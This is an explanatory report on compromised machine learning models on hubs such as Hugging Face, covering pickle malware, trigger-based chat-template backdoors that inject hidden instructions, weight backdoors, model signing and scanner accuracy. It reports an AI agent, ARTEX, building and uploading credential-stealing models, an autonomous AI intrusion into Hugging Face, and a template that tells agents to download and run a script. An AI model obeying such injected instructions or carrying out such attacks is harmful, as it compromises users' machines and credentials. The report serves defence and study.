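# Scanning and signing machine learning models before deployment, and who is responsible for a compromised model

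## What is a compromised model, and how does one reach the people who run it?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that its developer obtained by training on data. Training a large model is expensive, so many organisations instead download one that another company or a volunteer has published on a model hub, a website that hosts models. The largest hub is Hugging Face. A compromised model is one whose files, weights or stated origin someone has altered or faked, so that using it harms the person who runs it or third parties.

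Organisations have two main ways to catch a compromised model before they use it. Scanning means running a program over the model's files to find malicious content before anyone loads them. Signing means attaching a cryptographic proof that a particular person or organisation vouched for exactly these files. Both practices come from ordinary software, and both are harder to apply to models because most of a model consists of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

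There is a lot of material to check. In late November 2026 the security group Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* by the Hong Kong reporter 黃 (2026). That is close to the whole public hub, since Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026).

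### What a download contains

On a hub, each model has a repository, a folder of files with a record of changes. The repository can hold weights, configuration files, code, evaluation results and a model card (a page describing the model), according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*.

The weights account for nearly all of a model's size. A mid-sized language model has tens of billions of them, and nobody can predict the model's behavior by reading them. The much shorter configuration records the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers, and the tokenizer's settings. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model processes and generates.

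A conversational model also needs a chat template, which fewer users know about. The model receives its input as one long run of tokens, and the chat template is the program that inserts markers to separate the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the model's earlier replies. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each family of models expects its own markers, and that the wrong ones degrade the answers or make the model fail. Authors usually write templates in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops, partly because templates now have to handle things like calls to outside tools. The template runs every time someone sends a message, before the message reaches the model.

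Fogel and colleagues describe a downloadable model as weights paired with a template. The template processes the conversation so far, and the model computes its answer only from the result. Testing the weights with a clean template therefore reveals nothing about what the bundled template does.

Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the model has an unusual architecture that standard loading software does not support. Anyone who lets that code run gives a stranger's program the same access to files and networks that their own account has.

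### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Weights come in several file formats, and with some of them, just opening the file can do damage. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run code as the file loads. Safetensors, which Hugging Face promotes as a safe way to store and distribute weights, holds only the numbers and their labels, so loading it runs no code.

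GGUF is a file format for running language models on local machines. It packs the weights, tokenizer settings, architecture and chat template into a single file. The weights are usually quantized, meaning the publisher has rounded them to fewer bits to save memory. Going from sixteen bits per weight to four shrinks 27 billion weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 14, which a well-equipped personal computer can hold. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, and the format accounted for roughly 89.5% of the quantized models there.

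GGUF, once only a hobbyist's format, is now in wider use. Popular desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio are built on llama.cpp, a program that runs GGUF files. In September 2026, Hugging Face added efficient support for the format to Transformers, its library for developers (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*).

Loading a GGUF file should not run any code from it, but the file's chat template is itself a program, which the loading software runs in a Jinja2 interpreter at each request. If the software confines the interpreter properly, the template can only produce text. llama-cpp-python, a tool for running GGUF models from Python, once lacked this confinement, and the resulting flaw, CVE-2024-34359, let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Proper confinement fixes this flaw but does not limit what text a template can give the model.

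Users of safetensors face the same problem with text. Their weights file is inert, but the settings that control the conversation are in separate files alongside it. 黃 reports a warning from the firm Spectrum Security that tampering with those files works just as well.

### From developer to customer

Several parties often handle a model before it reaches users. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba is the original developer of the language model Qwen3.8-27B. It trained the model and released it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. By late October 2026, Hugging Face listed 7.52 million downloads.

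A fine-tuner may come next. Fine-tuning means training a model further on more data to change how it behaves, and many people do this and upload the result. For example, an account called DavidAU publishes an altered Qwen3.8-27B under a name that includes the words "uncensored" and "coder". The same listing showed 1.73 million downloads for it.

Then a converter turns the weights into a form that ordinary machines can run. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* is a conversion of Alibaba's release, and its page gives a one-line command that downloads the file and starts a server. Fine-tuners and converters are both publishers, since they upload models for others to use. Hugging Face, the hub, stores each version and serves it to anyone who requests it.

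The deployer is the organisation that runs the model in its own product or operations, such as a retailer that uses Unsloth's file in the help desk on its website. The retailer's customers are at the end of the chain, and they usually cannot tell which model answers their questions, let alone who converted it.

Converters matter because large developers tend to leave conversion to others. Fogel and colleagues point out that developers typically release weights at full precision rather than in a form ready to deploy, so users must trust people who may have no dealings with the developer. According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, there were 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and Unsloth was the third-largest source of such derivatives after Qwen and Google. Developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted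 for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

Downloads are still concentrated in a few repositories. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, the summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. On those figures, careful checks on about 45,000 repositories would cover nearly all downloads. The rest of the hub would remain open to anyone with a new account, and it is growing quickly. Users created about two million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, or some 6,500 a day, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026).

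Many users treat a high download count as a sign that a model is safe, which Fogel and colleagues regard as part of the problem. The count is a poor measure even of popularity, because automated build systems inflate it for small models, as Hugging Face acknowledges.

### Four kinds of compromise

Anyone in this chain who can publish a file can also publish a compromised one. The possible compromises fall into four categories.

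A compromised model may have ordinary malware in its files. The malware may be in a pickle file and run on loading, or it may be in the Python code that accompanies the weights. Attackers can also hide inert code in a model. Software that opens a GGUF file follows the file's index and stops at the last entry, so an attacker can append a program after that point without causing an error. 黃 describes a case of this from November 2026. Researchers have also shown that malware fits into the least significant bits of the weights and that the model still works. Inert code does nothing until another program, or a user the attacker has deceived, extracts and runs it.

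**A backdoor in the weights.** The attacker alters the model's weights so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. There is no malicious code to find. With a method called Virtual Prompt Injection, the model responds to the trigger as if someone had added a sentence of the attacker's choosing to the request. An attacker can plant such behaviour by poisoning the training data, fine-tuning the model or editing the weights directly. Fogel and colleagues consider the need for access to training the main limit on these methods. That limit is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune a downloaded copy and publish the result.

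**Malicious instructions in the settings.** An attacker can achieve much the same result with less effort by changing the chat template in a sound GGUF file and uploading the file again. When a user's message contains the trigger, the altered template adds hidden instructions to the model's input, before the operator's own. Otherwise, it works exactly like the original. Fogel and colleagues tested this on eighteen models from seven families. With the trigger present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average; without it, performance did not measurably change. The weights were identical to the developer's, so inspecting them would not have revealed the attack.

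The hidden text also enters the model's input as part of the prompt's structure, before the software adds the user's message, so a filter that inspects users' messages for suspicious instructions misses it. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions more reliably may be easier to exploit this way, in which case better models would not solve the problem.

**A false identity or an altered copy.** An uploader can publish a file under the name of a well-known model, or present a changed copy as a faithful conversion. 黃 reports that some attackers have used the names of popular unreleased models to catch people searching for them. Even if the file contains nothing malicious, a deployer may get a weaker model than it expects, or one whose licence forbids the intended use. A trusted name also helps attackers deliver malware, a backdoor or a tampered template to people who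 would never download from a stranger.

### Content and origin

Malicious code, backdoors and tampered templates do harm through what the files contain, whoever made them. A false identity misrepresents where a model came from. An altered copy usually involves both problems, since someone has changed the content and concealed who changed it.

Scanning checks the content of a model's files. It works best on malicious code, because a scanner can recognise code that opens a network connection or starts another program. Templates are readable text, so a scanner could in principle examine them too, but Fogel and colleagues found that the scanners on the major hubs concentrate on unsafe pickle loading and do little to check what the bundled settings mean. A backdoor in the weights is also part of the content, but it has no such recognisable form, so finding one requires other kinds of test.

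Signing lets a deployer check who published a model. The publisher computes a hash of the model file, a short value that changes if the file changes at all, and signs it with a key or an identity that only the publisher controls. A deployer can then recompute the hash from the downloaded file to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed. Provenance is the broader record of who made a model, from what data and earlier models, and by what steps. Somebody has to write an entry in that record before a signature can secure it.

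Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that publishers of open models should use Sigstore, a system that open-source programmers already use to sign software, to sign their models and prove facts about the datasets behind them. Besides deliberate attacks, they are concerned about models trained with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on data that the developer had no right to use. A scanner is unlikely to find either problem in the weights, but a good provenance record might reveal it.

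A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one can sign a model without knowing that somebody poisoned its training data. A scan looks for harmful content but does not verify who published the file, so a harmless file under a false name will pass.

Quantizing a model changes how most of its weights are stored, so the hash of Unsloth's file cannot match that of any file Alibaba released, even if Unsloth changed nothing else. A signature from Alibaba on the original would not cover the file the retailer runs. The retailer would have to trust Unsloth as well, or download Alibaba's weights and quantize them itself.

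## What have compromised models done so far?

Security researchers have been finding malicious models on Hugging Face since at least 2024. Most of them attacked the computer they ran on, by opening it to remote control or stealing passwords. There are few confirmed cases, though, and nobody has documented how much anyone lost.

### The first finds, 2024 and 2025

In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful code in them. The code was most often in files for PyTorch, a machine learning library that saves weights in pickle format. JFrog sells software security tools and checks every new model on Hugging Face several times a day.

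That figure overstates the danger. JFrog had excluded false alarms, but it acknowledged that researchers and bug hunters had written most of the "malicious" code to show that an attack was possible. One model only opened the calculator on a Mac, and JFrog's own staff had uploaded another as a test. JFrog told Ars Technica that ten of the models were truly malicious, according to l33tdawg's summary of the Ars Technica article, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). Hugging Face's own checks had missed all of the roughly 100 models.

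The model that JFrog studied most closely came from an account called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, which connects the user's machine to someone else's and lets that person run commands on it. (Press reports often call this a backdoor, but it gives access to a computer and is unrelated to behaviour trained into the weights.) The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggests that the author may have been a researcher. After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same code, with different addresses, in other models, including one whose model card warned people not to download it.

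Even if the author was only experimenting, a working reverse shell gives a stranger control of a user's machine. Hugging Face blocked another model from the same uploader after several user complaints that it was dangerous. JFrog took the complaints as a sign of real victims, though users could have noticed the malicious code without running it. JFrog also connected a decoy computer containing fake secrets to the attacker's server, but it received no commands before the connection dropped a day later.

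In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two more models that opened reverse shells. Screenshots of their pages suggest they had been online unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face's scanner had passed them because it could not properly read the deliberately damaged files. Hugging Face removed both models and improved the scanner.

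Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer who analysed these two models, thought they also looked like experiments because they did not imitate any popular model. One was called ballr7, a name similar to those JFrog had found a year earlier. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files, so an ordinary user was unlikely to trigger the attack by accident.

### Fake models in spring 2026

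A small case from March 2026 followed the same pattern. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository labelled as a Qwen2 language model that contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. It was online for three days and had 108 downloads. None of Hugging Face's scanners had raised a warning, though some had not yet finished. The researchers reported the model, and it is no longer on the hub. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, so this may have been another trial.

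A clearly criminal case followed in May. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS then published a repository with the same name, whose page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script to start the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes what happened next.

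On Windows, the script quietly downloaded a program that collected saved passwords and session cookies from web browsers, along with Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker. Websites use session cookies to recognize users who have already logged in, so a thief with a stolen cookie may be able to enter the account without a password or a second login step. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without showing an error.

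The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. Through the trending list, the high counts also brought the fake to the attention of people who had never searched for it.

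Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also traced six repositories with nearly the same malicious script to another account, which had uploaded them on 24 April and named them after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the servers involved had also distributed a program linked to an earlier attack on users of npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer concluded that the campaigns might be linked. If so, criminals who already targeted programmers through ordinary software had begun using a model hub as well.

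### Two discoveries in November 2026

On 24 November a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which contained code for stealing passwords and keys and had no working weights. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). ARTEX is designed to attack computer systems, and in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

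The malicious code looked for credentials on servers that run AI models and sent them to a repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The leaked material showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, which imitates a trusted service to collect people's logins. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model, which had no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning about it.

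Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the attack had reached a real victim. Only two of the 13 were fake models. Judging by ThreatRoundup's list, nine others tested how loading software handles malformed files, and the last two were set up to receive stolen data.

Malspark scanned the hub two days later. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious repositories among 3,273,389, with a total of 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Uploaders advertised the models in all five as "uncensored" or similar.

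Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows trojan (a malicious program hidden inside something the user wants) attached to the end of the model file. The trojan did nothing for several days. Then, on 26 November, the account replaced the chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command. A user who copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would unpack and start the trojan.

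The trojan could copy passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Trying to stop it would crash Windows. The attacker had named it "ollie", which 黃 takes as an imitation of Ollama.

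The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, targeted people who let an AI agent run commands on their computers. They contained no trojan, but when the user's message included "What is", the chat template added a false system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack would succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

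Fogel and colleagues had tested attacks of this kind in the laboratory, and Düzgün presents the two campaigns as evidence that attackers now use them on Hugging Face. The campaigns are modest evidence that the attacks succeed. Loading a Mir2k file did no harm by itself, and files downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the command to start it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's two models and 482 to the other three.

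*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November for breaching its content policy. By then the download count had risen by 379 to 2,807, though some of the new downloads may have come from people investigating the report rather than from new victims. Disabling the repositories did not remove files that people had already saved or copies hosted elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found that Ollama's public library still offered a model file whose hash matched one of the malicious files, and its page showed 173 downloads.

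### How common are compromised models?

These incidents involve only 38 repositories, including all ten of the models that JFrog called truly malicious in 2024. Several of those repositories were tests or probable experiments. Hugging Face now has more than three million public models.

Protect AI, a security firm that scans models for Hugging Face, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). The firm had examined more than four million models, so it flagged about 1.3% of them, with an average of nearly seven issues in each flagged model. These figures are weak evidence for The Next Web's claim that the problem of malicious models has grown, because an issue is a feature that might be dangerous, and many legitimate models have such features.

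Most flags of this kind may be mistaken. JFrog (2025) reviewed the models that Hugging Face marked as unsafe after scanning their pickle files and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. JFrog sells a competing scanner and was announcing its own partnership with Hugging Face, so it had a reason to make existing tools look bad. If the same rate applied to Protect AI's 51,700 models, about 2,000 would remain after excluding false positives, and these would still include researchers' demonstrations. This estimate is rough because the two firms counted different things.

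Malspark's scan gives a firmer figure for one type of attack. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, including all five malicious ones, a rate of about one in 45,000. The scan looked only for malicious chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it does not count every kind of malicious model. It also covers the hub on a single day, so it misses the AI agent's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier, and any other malicious models removed before the scan.

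The true number of attacks is probably higher than the confirmed number. The two models ReversingLabs reported went unnoticed for months, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning in several of the later cases. All the confirmed attacks relied on code or template text, which a person can read once someone has pointed it out. None involved a backdoor trained into the weights, but this is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because the investigators appear to have had no way to find one.

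Larger campaigns have used Hugging Face to spread malware without compromising any model. In January 2026 the security firm Bitdefender found criminals storing a malicious Android app on the site, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*. In November JFrog found 3,501 pages for fake game-cheating tools that led visitors to password-stealing software, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Those pages were Spaces, the part of the site where people host demonstrations. The same attackers created at least 201 model repositories, but some held only fake pages and others were empty. Including all of this in a count of "malicious repositories" would make the count many times larger and almost useless for judging the risk of running a model.

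### Downloads, victims and losses

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people an attack has reached. The fake Privacy Filter was listed with 244,000 downloads, compared with 108 for the fake Qwen2 model and 2,807 for Malspark's five repositories, but its attacker almost certainly faked the number. Its real audience could have been a few hundred people or many thousands. Even accurate counts measure downloads rather than people, as Düzgün acknowledges despite a headline about "2400+ victims". Many people who downloaded a file would never have run the command or script that the attack needed.

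No published account names an organisation that lost data or money through a compromised model. KIberblick states that the number of computers infected by the Malspark models is unknown. In its analysis, HiddenLayer describes what the fake Privacy Filter could steal but does not estimate how many people it stole from. The closest thing to a report from victims is still the handful of complaints that led Hugging Face to block a model in 2024.

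The lack of documented losses is partly because this kind of theft is hard to trace. A password stolen in May may be used to break into an email account in August, and the owner has little chance of connecting the break-in to a model. Password-stealing programs are also very common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* cites figures from the security firm KELA of at least 347 million stolen credentials and around 3.9 million infected machines. A few thousand infections from Hugging Face would be hard to notice among that many. Losses have probably occurred, but there is no sound basis for estimating them.

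The risk also depends heavily on what people download. The fakes came mostly from little-known accounts, and many used the names of established models or promised versions with the safety restrictions removed. Mir2k had created another 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, according to ThreatRoundup. A company that downloads a popular model directly from its developer runs a much smaller risk of this kind than someone who downloads an "uncensored" version from an unfamiliar account.

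Downloading models only from well-known developers does not protect against a break-in at the hub. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion into the company's systems from start to finish. The company had seen no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the attacker had replaced the files of a model such as Qwen3.8-27B, which has 7.5 million downloads, the harm could have reached far more people than any of the fakes did.

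## How well do scanners find malicious code in model files?

Scanners catch most of the malicious pickle files that researchers already know about. Some scanners also raise too many false alarms to investigate, and most ignore the code and chat templates that come with the weights.

Pickle gets the most attention because attackers have used it the most. It accounted for almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). It also remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PICKLEBALL* found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but it included older repositories, so the two figures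 do not show how quickly publishers are giving up the format.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python loads a pickle file with a small interpreter that reads the file's instructions one at a time. The interpreter keeps the values it is working with on a stack, a list from which it takes the most recently added item first. Most instructions only add a number, a piece of text or an empty list to the stack.

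An import instruction names a function or class, which Python then fetches from the software installed on the user's machine. A call instruction takes a function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back. Other instructions alter an existing object, for example by adding entries to a list. When Python reaches the stop instruction, the item on top of the stack is the finished model.

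Harmless files need all of these operations. When Python saves an object, it stores the object's values and the name of its class but not the class's code. To rebuild the object, Python has to import the class, create a new object and fill in the values. Some objects need more work. Python's *pickle* documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Loading the object reopens the text file and reads forward to the line where the object had stopped.

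An attacker can use the same instructions. The documentation also shows a tiny pickle file that imports Python's function for running operating-system commands and uses it to print "hello world". A destructive command would run the same way. The page warns that the module "is not secure" and that nobody should load pickle data from an untrusted source. Because the format allows this by design, no software update can remove the danger without breaking some legitimate files.

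A function's name is often not enough to tell whether a file is malicious. Many image-recognition models in the YOLO family use the Python function getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, to get the method that detects things in a picture. An attacker can also use getattr to reach a harmful function.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

A pickle file refers to functions by name, so a scanner can usually extract the names without loading the file. The simplest scanners then compare the names with a list.

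Protect AI's ModelScan checks models against a list of forbidden functions. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. It flagged 16 of the harmless models and missed nine of the malicious ones. Misses like these are hard to prevent because nobody can list every function in every Python library that an attacker might misuse.

Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, flags any function that isn't on its list of permitted ones. When Qin and colleagues tested it, it flagged 99.5% of the harmless models, so its warnings are of little use for identifying malicious ones. Its default list covers only a few of Python's built-in functions, whereas real models routinely use functions from machine learning libraries.

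PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two kinds of list. Qin and colleagues first ran it on 706 harmless models, and it wrongly flagged 177, a false positive rate of 25.1%. The sample was unusual because 685 of the models had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, and the other 21 were included because Hugging Face had labelled them "unsafe". Without those 21, the rate is still about 23%.

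The rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. Hugging Face's pickle scan labels files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". Of the 8,859 files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' survey, 2,998 were labelled "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". A user who ignored "caution" labels would therefore see few alarms. But Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious in them.

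### Loaders that refuse unlisted functions

A restricted loader checks functions against a list of allowed ones as the file loads and blocks any that are not on it. Nobody has to interpret a warning, but a harmless model will not load if it needs a function that the list omits.

PyTorch has a loader of this kind, the weights-only unpickler, which has been the default since version 2.6. It permits only a small set of functions for rebuilding weights. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Some libraries turn the restriction off to avoid such refusals. One is flair, a text-analysis library, whose users lose the protection without choosing to.

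Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce these failures by giving each library its own list of what a model file may import and a shorter list of what it may call. PickleBall creates these lists before anyone loads a model, by analysing the library's source code. It starts from the class that the finished model should belong to and works out which other classes and functions are needed to rebuild the model.

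PickleBall then replaces Python's ordinary pickle module and enforces both lists. If a file refers to an unlisted function, PickleBall substitutes a dummy and stops only if something tries to use the dummy. A model can therefore still load when the unlisted function belongs to leftover training records.

PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models from running their code. Of the 252 harmless models, 51 (20.2%) failed to load or work properly, compared with 95 under PyTorch's loader. YOLO models accounted for 44 of the 51 failures, so an organisation that relies on YOLO would find PickleBall close to unusable. Every model from 11 of the 16 libraries worked, and an organisation that uses only those libraries might never notice the restriction.

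Drawing up the lists took at most 30 seconds per library on a laptop, but Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand. An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no attack that had done so.

### Judging what a file does with a function

Lists judge a function mainly by its name. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues developed, examines how the file uses it.

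DITTO first uses the machine learning library's own loader to find the pickle instructions, so that it analyses the same ones that would run on a user's machine. It then works through them, running the routine steps and recording the risky ones without running them. Next it discards every step that does not affect a risky one, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. Finally, a language model uses the remaining steps to classify the file as either only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

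For one malicious file, DITTO reduced the full record from 258 steps to two: importing eval, a function that runs text as code, and calling it on text the attacker had written. DITTO passed a YOLO model because its record showed getattr fetching the detection module's normal method and nothing suspicious afterwards.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. It caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones over three runs, a false positive rate of 0.7%. PickleScan's false positive rate on this larger collection was 28.7%.

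These results depend on the language model that makes the final judgement, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Qin and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. The 24 missed models were demonstrations of an attack that did no real damage, so the weaker result is less alarming than it looks. In seven of the 20 false alarms with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but that is only weak evidence that it can resist such attacks.

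Of the 92 malicious files, 83 came from Kellas and colleagues' collection, and earlier scanners had found nearly all of those, so the tests mostly measure how well a tool recognises known kinds of attack. Even if future attacks were similar, a scanner that missed about 3% of them could get a perfect score on 92 files by luck.

### Running the model in isolation

A different method is to load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. ModelTracer, an early tool of this kind, missed 40 of Kellas and colleagues' 84 malicious models because it flagged only a few kinds of action.

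*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead lists what harmless models normally do. Models that use the same library behave much alike when they load, because the library handles most of the loading. The researchers ran about 1,600 harmless models, recorded their requests to the operating system and checked by hand that each kind of action was legitimate. This produced a list of four to 21 normal actions for each library and stage of use. Their tool, RE-MOAT, raises an alarm at anything else, such as a connection to a remote server while a model loads from a local file.

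RE-MOAT examined 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which the researchers inspected by hand and confirmed were malicious. That is about three in every 10,000 files, the best available figure for how common this kind of malicious file is on the hub. It is a minimum, since nobody inspected the files that RE-MOAT passed. The figure also leaves out about 12% of the files collected, which needed software the test machine did not have, and covers only what happens when a file is loaded.

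On Kellas and colleagues' collection, RE-MOAT's score depends on what counts as malicious. By the original labels, it missed 21 of the 80 malicious files in the test. Digregorio and colleagues argue that none of the 21 could compromise a computer, and 18 of them do little more than print a message. If only files that could compromise a computer count as malicious, RE-MOAT made no mistakes. This narrower definition is reasonable for an organisation that wants to keep its machines safe. A hub may still want to know about someone who uploads harmless trial attacks, because their next upload may be a real attack. Qin and colleagues, like Digregorio and colleagues, also found that one of the files labelled malicious was simply harmless.

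Attackers can evade scanners. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, and none of ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could process seven examples from earlier research on evasion. All three are open source, so an attacker can test a file against them before uploading it. DITTO detected the seven examples, but no one has thoroughly tested it or RE-MOAT against an attacker who knows how they work. RE-MOAT has no defence against a model that hides its behaviour while being observed.

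### How many alarms are real?

The table shows the error rates from these tests. Qin and colleagues' figures exclude files that a tool failed to scan. ModelScan failed to scan about a fifth of the files.

| Tool | Method | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Malicious files missed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 6.3% | 10.7% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 4.9% | 8.4% | Qin and colleagues |
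| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 28.7% | 0% | Qin and colleagues |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 99.5% | 1.2% | Qin and colleagues |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loading | 37.7% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | Restricted loading, with a list for each library | 20.2% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| DITTO | Analysis of how the file uses functions | 0.7% | 0% | Qin and colleagues |
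| ModelTracer | Running the model | 0% | 47.6% | Kellas and colleagues |
| RE-MOAT | Running the model | 0% | 0% or 26.2%, depending on the definition | Digregorio and colleagues |

Malicious files made up about a quarter of Kellas and colleagues' collection. They are far rarer on a real hub, so a larger share of the same scanner's alarms would be false there.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 files are malicious and a scanner detects all 10. If its false positive rate is 25.1%, it also flags about 2,507 of the 9,990 harmless files, so only 10 of about 2,517 alarms (0.4%) are real. If the rate is 0.7%, it flags about 70 harmless files, and 10 of about 80 alarms (12.5%) are real.

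Both scanners find every malicious file in this example, but PickleScan's alarms take far longer to check. If a specialist needs ten minutes per alarm, PickleScan's 2,517 alarms take about 420 hours and DITTO's 80 take about 13. DITTO is slower, at 4.2 seconds per file on a laptop against 0.2 for PickleScan. For 10,000 files, that means nearly 12 hours of computing instead of about half an hour, which is a small increase compared with the ten weeks of specialist time DITTO saves.

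RE-MOAT found three malicious files in 10,000 on Hugging Face. At that rate, an even smaller share of alarms would be real, about 0.1% with the higher false positive rate and about 4% with the lower one. This helps explain why JFrog judged more than 96% of Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels to be mistaken. When malicious files are this rare, even a very accurate scanner's alarms are usually false, but an alarm is still a reason to look at the file more closely.

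### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

An organisation can avoid the risk of pickle files running malicious code by accepting only safetensors files, since their loader never has to import or call functions named in the file. Kellas and colleagues note that independent audits have found the format secure.

Avoiding pickle is not enough if the replacement format still describes functions. In an earlier study, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two formats that store a model's structure as text, one from the machine learning library Keras and the other from a tool called Skops. They found six flaws in the loading software, each of which let a specially made file run an attacker's code. The software turns the text back into functions and classes, so any gap in its checks can let an attack through, even though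 the text looks like plain data. In an exchange about one of the flaws, Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code". The developers have fixed all six flaws.

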